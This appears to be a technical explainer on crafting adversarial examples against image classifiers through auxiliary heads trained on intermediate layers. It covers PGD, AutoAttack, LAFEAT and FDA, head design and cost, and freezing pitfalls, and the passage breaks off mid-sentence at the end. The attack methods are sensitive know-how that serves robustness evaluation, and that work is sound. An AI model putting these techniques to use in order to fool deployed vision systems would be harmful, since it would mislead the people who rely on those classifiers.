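# Crafting adversarial examples with auxiliary classifiers trained on a network's intermediate layers

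## Adversarial examples and the signal in intermediate layers

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a machine learning model gives the wrong answer. Photographs are the best-studied case. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, describes a network that recognises a robin with 98% confidence but misclassifies the same picture when each pixel is allowed to change by at most 4/255 of its range.

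Researchers attack image classifiers to measure their robustness, usually reported as robust accuracy, the share of test images a model still classifies correctly under attack. If the attack is weak, this figure is too high. Most attacks compute the change to the image from the network's final output, but others use the activations inside the network. Some of these rely on an auxiliary classifier (or head), a small classifier that the attacker trains to read one intermediate layer while the network stays fixed.

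### The attacker's problem

An image classifier is a chain of layers. With $N$ layers, or blocks of layers, it has the form

$$f(x)=f^{(N)}(\cdots f^{(2)}(f^{(1)}(x))\cdots)$$

where $x$ is the image. The last layer produces one number per class, the logits. The predicted class is the one with the largest logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Stopping the chain after layer $l$ gives the latent features $z^{(l)}$, the activations at that layer. In a convolutional network these form a stack of channels, each a small grid of values. Channels near the input respond to simple local textures, and channels near the output respond to whole objects.

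To attack an image $x$ with true class $y$, one looks for a nearby image $\hat x$ on which the classifier does as badly as possible:

$$\max_{\hat x}\; L(f(\hat x),y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\hat x-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon,\quad \hat x\in[0,1]^d$$

Here $L$ is the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the true class. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the perturbation budget $\epsilon$ caps it. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the usual budget is 8/255.

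Cross-entropy is a proxy for misclassification, which the margin tracks directly. The margin is the logit of the true class minus the largest logit of any other class, and the attack has succeeded when it is zero or negative. Cross-entropy can be higher for a right answer than for a wrong one. If the model gives the true class 30% and spreads the rest evenly over seven others, the loss is high but the answer is right. If it gives the true class 45% and another class 55%, the loss is lower but the answer is wrong.

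Nobody can solve this maximisation exactly for a network of realistic size, so an attack can fail even when an adversarial example exists. Robust accuracy measured by attack is therefore only an upper bound on the true value.

### Projected gradient descent and momentum

The workhorse method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard first-order attack. It repeats one update:

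$$\hat x_{i+1}=P\big(\hat x_i+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{\hat x_i}L(f(\hat x_i),y))\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla L$ tells the attacker how the loss changes as each pixel changes. Taking its sign throws away the size and keeps the direction, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by the full step size $\alpha$. That is the steepest move available when the budget applies to each pixel separately. The projection $P$ then clips each pixel back to within $\epsilon$ of its original value and into the valid range. The search usually starts from the original image plus uniform random noise inside the budget. (Despite the name, the method climbs the loss.)

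The names in this family of attacks overlap. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) describes the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) as taking a single step, I-FGSM as taking several smaller steps, and PGD as adding a random start and clipping.

Momentum replaces the current gradient with a running sum of past ones. In the version of Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, the update is

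$$g_{t+1}=\mu\, g_t+\frac{\nabla_{x}L(f(\hat x_t),y)}{\|\nabla_{x}L(f(\hat x_t),y)\|_1},\qquad \hat x_{t+1}=\hat x_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

The decay factor $\mu$ sets how much of the accumulated gradient carries over to the next iteration, and $\mu=0$ gives I-FGSM. Gradients differ widely in scale between iterations, so dividing each by its $\ell_1$ norm keeps a single large one from dominating the sum. The accumulated direction is steadier, which makes the attack less likely to get stuck in a poor local maximum.

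Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on several images, starting from 100,000 random points within the perturbation budget for each, and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much better maxima. This has held up fairly well on their own models, but not on other people's defences.

### What the attacker knows and wants

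In a white-box attack, the evaluator has the target model's weights and gradients and can run PGD on it. In a transfer attack, the evaluator computes the perturbation on a source model and tries it on a target model whose gradients are unavailable. Guo and colleagues also distinguish a grey-box case, in which the attacker knows, for example, the architecture but not the weights.

In an untargeted attack, the attacker accepts any wrong answer. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a class $t$ in advance, and the update lowers the loss for $t$ instead of raising the loss for $y$. The score is the targeted success rate, the share of attacked images that the target model assigns to $t$. Targeted attacks are harder than untargeted ones and arguably more informative on ImageNet, a collection of photographs usually divided into 1,000 classes. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated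 Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman is not much of a failure.

### AutoAttack, the standard white-box test

PGD leaves choices to the person running it, such as the step size, the number of iterations and the loss. Choose badly and a weak defence looks strong. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack to take those choices away. It runs four attacks with fixed settings:

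- Auto-PGD (APGD) on cross-entropy, untargeted. APGD is PGD with momentum and an automatic step size. It starts at $2\epsilon$ and halves the step at set checkpoints if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss found has stalled.
- APGD on a second loss, the Difference of Logits Ratio (DLR), aimed in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
- The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), also aimed at nine classes, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision.
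- Square Attack, a random search that uses the model's scores but no gradients, with 5,000 queries.

Each white-box run uses 100 iterations. An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds on it, so attacks that succeed on different images increase the total number broken.

Croce and Hein tried this on 49 deterministic models from published defences. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported for all but one model, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13. The robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%, while several later defences that had been reported as more robust turned out to be weaker.

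AutoAttack is still the default attack in 2026, largely because the public leaderboard RobustBench uses it to rank models. *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares robust models with ordinary ones, takes its robustness figures from that leaderboard. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cites AutoAttack's fixed hyperparameters, automatic convergence checks and variety of attacks as reasons to use it.

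Readers should still check which version of AutoAttack a paper ran. The evaluation in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) drops FAB, cuts the iterations from 100 to 40, and uses a quarter of the test images. Its accuracies are about 0.5% higher than the leaderboard's.

The full version does not measure the worst case either. Croce and Hein offered it as a minimal test. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, object that it reports results for one perturbation budget at a time, does not show how far its result is from the worst case, and does not let the user adjust how much computation it uses. When they varied the perturbation budget under the $\ell_2$ norm, 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking.

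### How a loss at the output misleads

Cross-entropy can saturate. Its gradient with respect to the image is

$$\nabla_x L=(p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\ne y}p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of class $i$ and $p_i$ its probability. When the model is nearly certain of the true class, $p_y$ is close to 1 and every other $p_i$ is close to 0, so every coefficient shrinks toward zero. Floating-point arithmetic then rounds the gradient to exactly zero, and PGD stands still. Multiplying a network's logits by a large constant produces this effect without changing one decision.

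Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 defence in just this state. Its accuracy on clean images was 81.30%, and APGD on cross-entropy only got it down to 79.67%. The full AutoAttack reached 40.22%. Dividing the logits by a constant was enough to make plain PGD far more effective. The DLR loss has this correction built in:

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y)=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}}$$

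The numerator is the margin and the denominator is the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, so rescaling the logits does not change the loss. A surrogate loss is a loss like this one, which an attack maximises in place of cross-entropy because its gradients are more useful.

A defence's design can also flatten or break the gradient, an effect Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients. Some defences include a step with no usable derivative, others inject randomness, and others run such a long chain of computation that the gradient vanishes or explodes. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from one 2018 conference and found that seven relied on the effect. They broke six of those completely and one in part. They also give warning signs that are easy to check: one-step attacks that beat iterative ones, black-box attacks that beat white-box ones, random sampling that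 succeeds where gradients fail, or a success rate that stays below 100% even with an unlimited budget.

An intermediate layer offers a way round some of this. By the chain rule, the gradient of the output loss is a product of two factors,

$$\nabla_x L=J_l^{\top}\,\nabla_{z^{(l)}}L$$

where $J_l$ holds the derivatives of the latent features with respect to the image. A loss attached at layer $l$ keeps the first factor and replaces the second. If the trouble arises after layer $l$, for instance in badly scaled logits, it drops out. If it arises earlier, say in a non-differentiable filter in front of the network, it stays, and the attacker still needs a remedy such as the one Athalye and colleagues use, which treats the filter as if it did nothing when computing the gradient. LAFEAT, the white-box attack of Yu, Gao and Xu (2021), in *Piercing Through Adversarial Defenses with Latent Features*,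 mixes the logits of a head at an intermediate layer with the network's own, so that part of its gradient bypasses the later layers.

In transfer attacks, the perturbation can fit one architecture too closely. Dong and colleagues crafted adversarial images against the ImageNet network Inception v3 and tested them on the related Inception v4. I-FGSM fooled the source model every time but the target only 22.8% of the time. Single-step FGSM fooled the source less often, at 72.3%, but the target slightly more often, at 28.2%. The extra iterations in I-FGSM had fitted the perturbation to peculiarities of the source. Adding momentum to I-FGSM raised its success rate on the target to 48.8%, and it still fooled the source every time.

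### Moving the features directly

If two networks learn similar features and differ mostly in how they use them, an attack on the features should transfer between the networks better than an attack on the output. Two methods from 2019 test this idea without training anything.

The Activation Attack, from Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples*, is targeted. It takes an image $x_t$ of the desired class and pulls the features of the attacked image toward it:

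$$\min_{\hat x}\;\big\|z^{(l)}(x_t)-z^{(l)}(\hat x)\big\|_2$$

The optimiser is the momentum method above, run for ten iterations with steps of $\epsilon/10$. The attack does not use the source model's class scores. The image $x_t$ comes from a library of 100 images per class for CIFAR-10 and 20 per class for ImageNet, and is the one whose features are furthest from those of the source image.

On CIFAR-10, with a DenseNet-121 as source and a ResNet-50 as target, the intermediate-layer attack had a targeted success rate of 75.1%, against 42.5% for the momentum attack at the output. With a VGG19 source, the rates were 55.6% and 37.7%. These figures come from the best layer in each source model and a perturbation budget of 0.07 (about 18/255), more than twice the usual size. An attacker could find the best layer by testing on a stand-in for the target, because the curve of success against depth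 had the same shape for every target model tested.

On ImageNet, by contrast, targeted success barely rose, from 2.25% to 2.57%, even though the share of images that the target model misclassified rose from 47.8% to 80.6%. Pushing features away from the correct class transferred well, but pushing them toward a chosen class did not.

The Intermediate Level Attack, from Huang, Katsman and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack*, needs no target image. It begins with an adversarial example $x'$ that some other attack has produced, and treats the change this makes at layer $l$ as a hint about direction. It then looks for a new image $x''$, within the same pixel budget, that pushes the features further that way:

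$$\max_{x''}\;\Delta''\cdot\Delta',\qquad \Delta'=z^{(l)}(x')-z^{(l)}(x),\quad \Delta''=z^{(l)}(x'')-z^{(l)}(x)$$

The reasoning is that the budget limits how far the pixels can move but does not directly fix how far the features move, so an attack can disturb the features more without making the pixel changes more visible. A second version of the loss separates the size of the feature change from its direction and adds a weight to balance the two. This version can do better, but the weight needs tuning for each model.

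*Intermediate Level Adversarial Attack for Enhanced Transferability*, an earlier paper from the same group (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2018), shows that the method improves transfer but weakens the white-box attack. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet18 source, twenty iterations of I-FGSM left a GoogLeNet with 58.6% accuracy, while ten iterations of I-FGSM followed by ten of the new attack left it with 36.1%. The ResNet18's own accuracy under attack rose from 3.3% to 7.4%. The improvement in transfer is smaller when the starting attack already uses momentum. In the 2019 experiments with such an attack, GoogLeNet's accuracy fell from 45.1% to 37.7%.

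To choose the layer, the group measured how much the attack enlarged the disturbance at every depth and picked the latest layer that showed a peak. This rule needs only the source model, and its choice came close to the best layer found by testing the attack on the target models.

### From one image to a whole class

Neither method models classes at the layer it attacks. The Intermediate Level Attack takes its direction from an attack on the output, so any errors in that attack carry over. The direction used by the Activation Attack comes from a single photograph, which includes content unrelated to its class, such as the background behind a plane.

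At layer $l$, the Activation Attack moves the features along $z^{(l)}(x_t)-z^{(l)}(\hat x)$, the straight line to the target image's features. Each coordinate contributes in proportion to how much the two images differ in it, including coordinates that encode the sky or the camera angle. A linear head trained on the same layer gives class $c$ the score $w_c\cdot z^{(l)}+b_c$. The gradient of this score with respect to the features is $w_c$, which is fitted to many labelled images and should therefore give little weight to features that vary within the class without helping to identify it.

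Inkawhich and colleagues (2019) found that no layer of their ImageNet DenseNet separated the classes well, and reasoned that moving toward one example of a class might not lead into a large region of that class. They suggested aiming for the average of many examples. This would remove the peculiarities of a single image, but distance to an average still weights all directions equally, whether or not they distinguish the classes. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues, 2020) uses trained classifiers instead. Its Feature Distribution Attack (FDA) fits a binary classifier for each class and layer, then perturbs the image to raise the predicted probability of the target class.

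LAFEAT and FDA differ in their heads, their losses and their threat models, but they share a procedure:

1. Freeze the trained network. Its weights stay fixed, and so do its batch normalisation statistics, the stored averages it uses to rescale activations.
2. Attach a head to the output of layer $l$.
3. Train the head on labelled images that pass through the frozen network, updating only the head's own parameters.
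4. Attack through the head. Compute the gradient of its loss with respect to the image, alone or mixed with the network's own output, and take PGD or momentum steps inside the budget.
5. Discard the head and classify the finished image with the original model. In a white-box attack that is the network from step 1, and in a transfer attack it is the separate target. An image that fools only the head does not count.

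## Building and training the auxiliary classifiers

In a residual network (a convolutional network whose blocks each add their output to their input), the latent features that a head takes as input might have 1,024 channels of 14 by 14 values each, or 200,704 numbers per image. The LAFEAT and FDA designs differ mainly in how they handle the 14 by 14 grid, which largely determines the computing resources they need. LAFEAT averages each channel's grid into a single number. The original FDA head gives every position its own weights, and a later version slides small filters across the grid.

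### LAFEAT: pooling and one linear layer

The LAFEAT head covers all the classes at once:

$$h^{(l)}(z^{(l)})=\mathrm{pool}(z^{(l)})\,\phi^{(l)}+\eta^{(l)}$$

Global average pooling replaces each of the $C$ channels with its mean over the grid. The $C \times K$ matrix $\phi^{(l)}$ maps those means to logits for $K$ classes, and $\eta^{(l)}$ adds one bias per class, for a total of $K(C+1)$ parameters. In the wide residual networks common on CIFAR-10, the last blocks have 640 channels, so a ten-class head there has 6,410 parameters.

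Pooling also limits what the head can contribute to the attack. For a channel $k$ with a grid of $H$ by $W$ positions, the gradient of the score for class $c$ is

$$\frac{\partial h_c}{\partial z_{k,i,j}}=\frac{\phi_{k,c}}{HW}$$

which is the same at every position $(i,j)$. The head can push a whole channel up or down, but it cannot favour the top left corner over the bottom right. Any spatial detail in the perturbation comes from the layers between the image and the head.

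Yu and colleagues attach one of these heads to every residual block and train it on the model's training set with softmax cross-entropy and stochastic gradient descent (SGD) until it converges. The final layer already produces logits, so it needs no head.

"Until convergence" is a clearer instruction here than it usually is in deep learning, because the features are fixed and the head is linear. The loss is therefore convex in $\phi$ and $\eta$, and training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. However, if a deep layer separates the training classes perfectly, the loss has no finite minimum, so the weights and logits keep growing with further training even after the predictions stop changing. LAFEAT cancels the effect of this growth on the attack by dividing the logits by their own margin.

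In practice, convergence takes something like 100 epochs, or passes through the training set. *LAFEAT attack*, the instructions in Yu, Gao and Xu's code repository, gives that figure for a CIFAR-10 model defended with TRADES, a training method that penalises a network when its outputs for an image and for an adversarial version of it differ. With 50,000 training images, 100 epochs makes 5 million image presentations. The repository also includes the trained heads, so anyone testing that model can skip the training or check their own heads against the originals.

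### FDA: one yes-or-no classifier per class and layer

An FDA head estimates $p(y=c\mid z^{(l)})$, the probability that the features at layer $l$ came from an image of class $c$.

In the original design, Inkawhich and colleagues flatten the feature map into a vector and feed it to a network with two hidden layers of 200 units and a single output. They use the same architecture at every layer, changing only the number of inputs, and train on the whole ImageNet training set. They don't report the optimiser, batch size or number of epochs. They describe the batches as "unbiased", which could mean half positives and half negatives, or just a random draw.

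The team probed 14 layers of a DenseNet-121, 14 of a ResNet-50 and 10 of a VGG19. To limit the number of heads, they picked ten classes at random, including fire truck, hippo and parachute, but this still required 380 heads. After finding the best layer in each network, they trained heads for all 1,000 classes at two layers, one in the DenseNet and one in the ResNet. They left out the VGG19 because attacks computed on it had transferred poorly.

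Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy*, replaced the fully connected head with a convolutional one and published its settings in full. The architecture is:

- a 3×3 convolution with 128 filters, stride 1 and padding 1, then a ReLU (which sets negative values to zero) and 2×2 max-pooling with stride 2;
- the same convolution, ReLU and pooling again;
- dropout with probability 0.3, then a linear layer with one output.

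Each head trains for 8,000 iterations on batches of 64 images, with momentum 0.9 and weight decay 0.0005. The learning rate starts at 0.001 and drops to 0.0001 at iteration 6,000. The team used this architecture at every depth for simplicity, but thought that tailoring it to each layer might model the features better.

A weighted sampler makes positives and negatives equally common. Only one ImageNet image in a thousand belongs to the class, so without the sampler, a head that always predicted "no" would be right 99.9% of the time, and about fifteen batches in sixteen would contain no positives.

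With balancing, though, half of the 512,000 images used to train a head are positives. An ImageNet class has at most about 1,300 training images, so each positive is repeated roughly 200 times. The other 256,000 draws come from about 1.28 million negatives, so more than four fifths of the negatives are never used. Dropout and weight decay help keep the head from overfitting to the repeated positives.

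The head's probabilities also assume a world in which half of all images belong to the class. For an ideal classifier, the correction is a constant shift:

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{balanced}}}{1-p_{\text{balanced}}}=\log\frac{p_{\text{natural}}}{1-p_{\text{natural}}}+\log 999$$

A 90% output from a head trained on balanced data therefore corresponds to a probability under 1% at ImageNet's natural class frequencies. This has little effect on an attack that uses one head alone, because adding a constant to the logit doesn't change the direction of its gradient. But the size of the output matters when it is read as a calibrated probability or added to other loss terms.

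### Keeping the network frozen

Fixing a network's weights does not fully freeze it, so Yu and colleagues also hold its batch normalisation statistics constant and switch off its dropout.

The network's weights are the obvious thing to freeze while training an auxiliary head. If the head's loss could update them, the layers below the head would change in ways that make its classification task easier. The head might end up very accurate, but on a different network from the one being tested.

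Batch normalisation is easier to get wrong. For each channel it computes

$$\mathrm{BN}(u)=\gamma\,\frac{u-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\delta}}+\beta$$

where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned weights and $\delta$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In evaluation mode, $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the stored averages from the network's original training. In training mode they are the mean and variance of the current batch, and the layer also moves its stored averages toward them. PyTorch, the software library that both teams used, gives each new batch a weight of 10% by default. After 100 batches the original averages contribute $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.003%, of the stored values. The optimiser has not touched a single weight, and yet the network has changed.

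This does little damage if the images resemble the original training data, because the new averages will be close to the old ones. Balanced FDA batches make the averages drift, because half of every batch might come from a single class, such as fire trucks. A model trained on adversarial examples may have computed its averages on perturbed images, in which case clean images will also shift them.

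Restoring the averages afterwards does not fully fix the problem, because in training mode an image's features depend on the other images in its batch. The head has therefore learned from features that the network will not produce during the attack. Dropout inside the network causes a similar mismatch by zeroing activations at random. If it stays on during the attack, the gradient also changes randomly from step to step.

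The convolutional FDA head has its own dropout, which should be on during training and off during the attack, while the network underneath stays in evaluation mode throughout. In PyTorch, putting a combined model into training mode switches every part of it, including the frozen network. The frozen network needs both evaluation mode and gradients turned off for its weights, because batch normalisation can still update its averages without those gradients, and an optimiser can still change the weights in evaluation mode.

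Both kinds of error can make a white-box evaluation misleading. Success against an altered copy doesn't show that the attack works on the model under test, and a mismatched head weakens the attack, which makes the model look more robust than it is. An altered source network matters less in a transfer attack, because success is measured on a separate target model, but a mismatched head can still lower the success rate.

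The checks take little compute. Every weight and stored average should be exactly the same before and after training. An image's features should also agree, up to rounding error, whether the image is run through the network alone or as part of a batch.

Training the auxiliary classifiers requires no gradient through the frozen network, so gradient tracking can be turned off there. This saves a good deal of memory because the software doesn't store the network's activations. Tracking must be on again for the attack, which needs a gradient all the way back to the pixels. Although freezing the weights doesn't block that gradient, leftover code that disables tracking will.

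### What the heads cost

Inkawhich and colleagues modelled all 1,000 classes at two layers, both with 1024×14×14 feature maps. The table lists the size of each classifier design for these feature maps, assuming 32-bit parameters.

| Head | Parameters for one class | Parameters for 1,000 classes | Storage for 1,000 classes | Multiplications per image for 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled linear (LAFEAT) | 1,025 | 1.03 million | 4 MB | 1 million |
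| Fully connected (first FDA) | 40.2 million | 40.2 billion | 161 GB | 40 billion |
| Convolutional (later FDA) | 1.33 million | 1.33 billion | 5.3 GB | 238 billion |

Nearly all of the fully connected head's weights are in its first layer, which connects 200,704 inputs to 200 hidden units. This binary classifier has about 40 million weights, while the entire ResNet-50 whose activations it classifies has about 26 million.

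In the convolutional head, the first convolution has 1,024 × 128 × 9 = 1,179,648 weights and the second has 147,456. Two pooling steps shrink the grid from 14 to 7 to 3, so the last layer has only 128 × 3 × 3 = 1,152. Inkawhich and colleagues call this design "significantly more parameter efficient", and at this depth in the network the fully connected head has thirty times as many parameters. The gap widens nearer the input. On one of the ResNet-50's 512×28×28 feature maps, the fully connected head doubles to 80 million parameters, while the convolutional head falls to about 740,000.

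The convolutional head has fewer parameters than the fully connected one, so it needs less memory. But it performs about six times as many multiplications per image, because a convolution reuses its weights at every position of the grid.

Training time is the larger problem. Each convolutional head is trained on 8,000 × 64 = 512,000 images, which is less than half a pass over ImageNet. Modelling 1,000 classes at one layer takes 512 million image presentations, or about 400 passes. The strongest version of the attack uses five layers of the source network at once, which brings the total to 5,000 heads and about 2,000 passes. The heads are independent, so they can all be trained in parallel, which shortens the wait but does not reduce the total computation.

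Sharing the extracted features among all 1,000 heads reduces the total computation roughly sevenfold. Computing ResNet-50 features at this depth takes about 3.1 billion multiplications per image, and training one convolutional head on them takes about half a billion more. With sharing, the features are computed once for all the heads, but each head still needs its own half a billion multiplications per image.

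Storing the features for the ImageNet training set would also take about a terabyte, at 0.8 MB per image. With the features on disk, each head can still draw its own balanced batches. Alternatively, the heads can be trained in parallel on the same batches, with features computed on the fly. This needs no feature storage but gives up balanced sampling, so positives would need a larger weight in the loss.

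The pooled linear head avoids nearly all of this. Pooling reduces each image to 1,024 numbers, so all of ImageNet fits in about 5 GB. CIFAR-10 at 640 channels takes 128 MB. An evaluator can run the network over the training set once, save the averages, and train on them for as many epochs as needed. This rules out random cropping and flipping unless the evaluator stores several versions of each image. During the attack, Yu and colleagues found that the head added no more than 0.008% overhead for any model they tested, with no discernible effect on the time per iteration.

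These totals assume that the attacker wants to target every class. An attacker who wants images misread as one particular class needs only one FDA head per layer. Training these heads for five layers takes 2.56 million presentations, or two passes over ImageNet. Inkawhich and colleagues defend their ten-class experiments on similar grounds, arguing that a real adversary would probably care about only a few pairs of source and target classes.

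### One multi-class head or many binary ones

When an attack has to cover many classes, a single multi-class head takes less compute than a separate head for each class. It is also practical in a white-box attack because it outputs one logit per class, as the network does, so LAFEAT can add the two sets of logits together. Its margin shows whether the head still assigns the features at that layer to the true class.

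Binary heads trained separately have no common scale, so comparing their scores is less reliable. Inkawhich and colleagues compared them once by passing the logits of ten heads through one softmax to measure how closely each layer matched the network's output. They warned that the shapes of the curves were more meaningful than the values.

For a targeted attack, a binary head's logit is a clearer objective than a multi-class head's. Softmax depends only on differences between logits, so raising all of a multi-class head's logits equally leaves its predictions unchanged. An attack that only maximizes the target's logit may therefore achieve nothing, because the other logits can rise with it. A binary head's logit measures the evidence for one class against all others, so raising it always increases that head's estimated probability of the target. Binary heads also allow new target classes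 to be added without retraining the existing heads.

FDA's heads are nonlinear as well, which probably matters more on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. With 1,000 classes and features from the middle of a network, a linear layer over channel averages may be too crude to separate one breed of dog from another. This isn't really an argument for binary heads, though, because the number of outputs and the shape of the classifier are separate choices. LAFEAT and FDA differ in both, as well as in their data sets and in what the attacker knows, so their results can't be used to tell which choice matters.

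An obvious compromise, which neither method uses, is a convolutional head with 1,000 outputs instead of one. At the same layer it would have about 2.5 million parameters, less than twice as many as a single binary head, and every training image would help train it for all the classes at once. It would be sensible to try for an attack on all of ImageNet. For a ten-class white-box test, it is hard to use less compute than the pooled linear head does. A handful of binary convolutional heads takes little enough compute to be practical for a single ImageNet target.

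## Attacking a fully known model through its hidden layers

Given a trained head on layer $l$, the simplest white-box attack applies the ordinary PGD update to the head's loss, $L(h^{(l)}(z^{(l)}),y)$, and does not use the network's own logits until the end. Yu and colleagues call this attack LPGD.

This computation does not use the layers after $l$, so each iteration can stop at layer $l$. The later layers affect only the complete network's classification of the finished image. The attack works if those layers cannot correct the wrong features they receive.

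Attacks through hidden layers predate LAFEAT. *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (2019) proposed one under the $\ell_\infty$ norm that performed about as well as PGD, so Guo and colleagues overstate LAFEAT's novelty when they credit it with pioneering gradient attacks on latent features. LAFEAT's new contribution was training classifiers to guide the attack.

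### LPGD on seven defences

Yu and colleagues first tried LPGD on an undefended wide residual network. They ran ten iterations against the 17th convolutional layer on CIFAR-10 airplane images, then compared the most active channels before and after the attack at six depths. The differences grew in the deeper layers, and the network misclassified the images. Almost any attack fools an undefended network, so this experiment illustrates how the changes spread through the layers but provides little evidence of the method's strength.

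Their second test is more informative. They took seven published defences that had reported high robustness against PGD:

- Neural Level Sets and Sensible Adversarial Learning, which train on substitute objectives for robustness;
- Feature Scattering, which makes its training examples by pushing the features of clean and perturbed images apart;
- Adversarial Interpolation Training;
- Manifold Regularization and Prototype Conformity Loss, which add penalties meant to smooth the loss around each image;
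- Stylized Adversarial Defense, which uses a neural network to generate adversarial training examples.

For each model, the team attacked the last seven residual blocks one at a time, with 100 iterations per block, and measured the accuracy of the final output. For comparison, they ran 100 iterations of PGD on the final output. PGD had left six of the seven models with accuracies between about 60% and 80%. Attacks on an early block often fooled the final output too, which surprised the team, and some of the models "could fail spectacularly". The paper plots these accuracies but doesn't tabulate them, so the exact size of the effect for each block is hard to state.

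Yu and colleagues suggest that a network's loss can be flat around an image while its latent features are not. That may be right, but their experiment doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that PGD did badly because of a fault near the output. They chose defences on which PGD was already known to do badly, including Neural Level Sets, in which Croce and Hein found saturated logits. Attacking through a classifier on an earlier layer avoids such a fault, whether or not the features are especially fragile.

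AutoAttack uses only the output, and it reduced all seven defences to about 40% accuracy or lower. An attack with better losses and step sizes could therefore exploit much of the weakness through the output alone. A fairer control for LPGD would be PGD on rescaled output logits, with the same number of iterations. If LPGD still lowered accuracy more, the intermediate features would be the more likely explanation.

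### From one head to a mixture

LPGD has a drawback for measuring robustness because it maximises the auxiliary head's loss rather than the full network's. The head may misclassify an image that the full network still classifies correctly, and LPGD will then keep raising the head's loss without any information about how to change the full network's output.

LAFEAT therefore attacks the head and the output together. In its most general form, every layer has a head and a weight, the weights add up to one, and the attack follows the gradient of a surrogate loss on the weighted sum of all the logits. An ideal attacker would also choose the best heads, step sizes and surrogate loss for each model. This search is impractical because testing even one combination means attacking a large set of images. Yu and colleagues simplify it by combining the output with only one head at a time.

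Write $z_{\text{out}}$ for the network's logits, $z_{\text{head}}$ for the head's, and $m_{\text{out}}$ and $m_{\text{head}}$ for their margins. The attack starts from the original image, with or without random noise, and repeats these steps for $i=0,\dots,I-1$:

1. Run $\hat x_i$ through the network once and collect both sets of logits.
2. If $m_{\text{out}}\le 0$, the network is wrong. Stop and return $\hat x_i$.
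3. Set the head's weight $\beta_i$ to $\beta$ if $m_{\text{head}}>0$, and to zero otherwise.
4. Divide each set of logits by its own margin and mix them:

$$\tilde z=(1-\beta_i)\frac{z_{\text{out}}}{m_{\text{out}}}+\beta_i\frac{z_{\text{head}}}{m_{\text{head}}}$$

5. Compute $g=\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{\hat x_i}L(\tilde z/t,\,y))$, where $L$ is cross-entropy and the temperature $t$ is 1 in all the experiments.
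6. Set the step size to $\alpha_i=2\epsilon(1-i/I)$.
7. Take a momentum step inside the budget.

If the loop runs out, the attack returns $\hat x_I$.

The LAFEAT paper uses $\beta$ with two opposite meanings. It is the head's share in the equation that introduces the mixture and in the plot of accuracy against $\beta$, but the output's share in the pseudocode and in a line of notation just below that equation. The steps above and everything that follows use the first meaning.

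Confusing the two meanings of $\beta$ can make the attack fail. The pseudocode sets $\beta_i=1$ once the head is wrong, so that the attack uses only the output. Someone who copies that line but treats $\beta$ as the head's share will instead put all the weight on a head that the attack has already fooled. That head's margin is negative, so dividing by it reverses the gradient, and the attack starts to restore the head's correct answer.

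The meaning of $\beta$ also affects which attacks the search covers. Yu and colleagues try values from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. If $\beta$ is the head's share, this grid includes an attack on the output alone but not one on the head alone. If it is the output's share, the reverse is true.

A second mismatch is that the equation mixes the raw logits and then rescales the result once, while the pseudocode rescales each set of logits before mixing. The pseudocode is the version to implement, as a numerical example shows.

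### What dividing by the margin does

Suppose there are three classes and the first is correct. The network's logits are (40, 30, 10) and the head's are (2, 1.5, 0). The mixture uses $\beta=0.5$.

| Logits | True class | Second class | Third class | Margin | Probability of true class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output, raw | 40 | 30 | 10 | 10 | 0.99995 |
| Output, scaled | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
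| Head, raw | 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.57 |
| Head, scaled | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.72 |
| Equal mixture | 4 | 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.72 |

The raw output is close to saturation, so the gradient of its cross-entropy has coefficients of about −0.000045 on the true class and +0.000045 on the second class. For the mixture, the coefficients on the three mixed logits are −0.285, +0.263 and +0.022.

PGD can still follow a gradient this small unless it rounds to zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, the coefficient on the true class rounds to zero once the margin passes about 17. The coefficient on the runner-up stays nonzero until the margin reaches between 87 and 104, depending on how the hardware handles very small numbers. PGD can therefore still use the output in the example. Multiplying its logits by ten would raise the margin to 100, where the whole gradient may round to zero, but would leave the scaled logits exactly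 the same.

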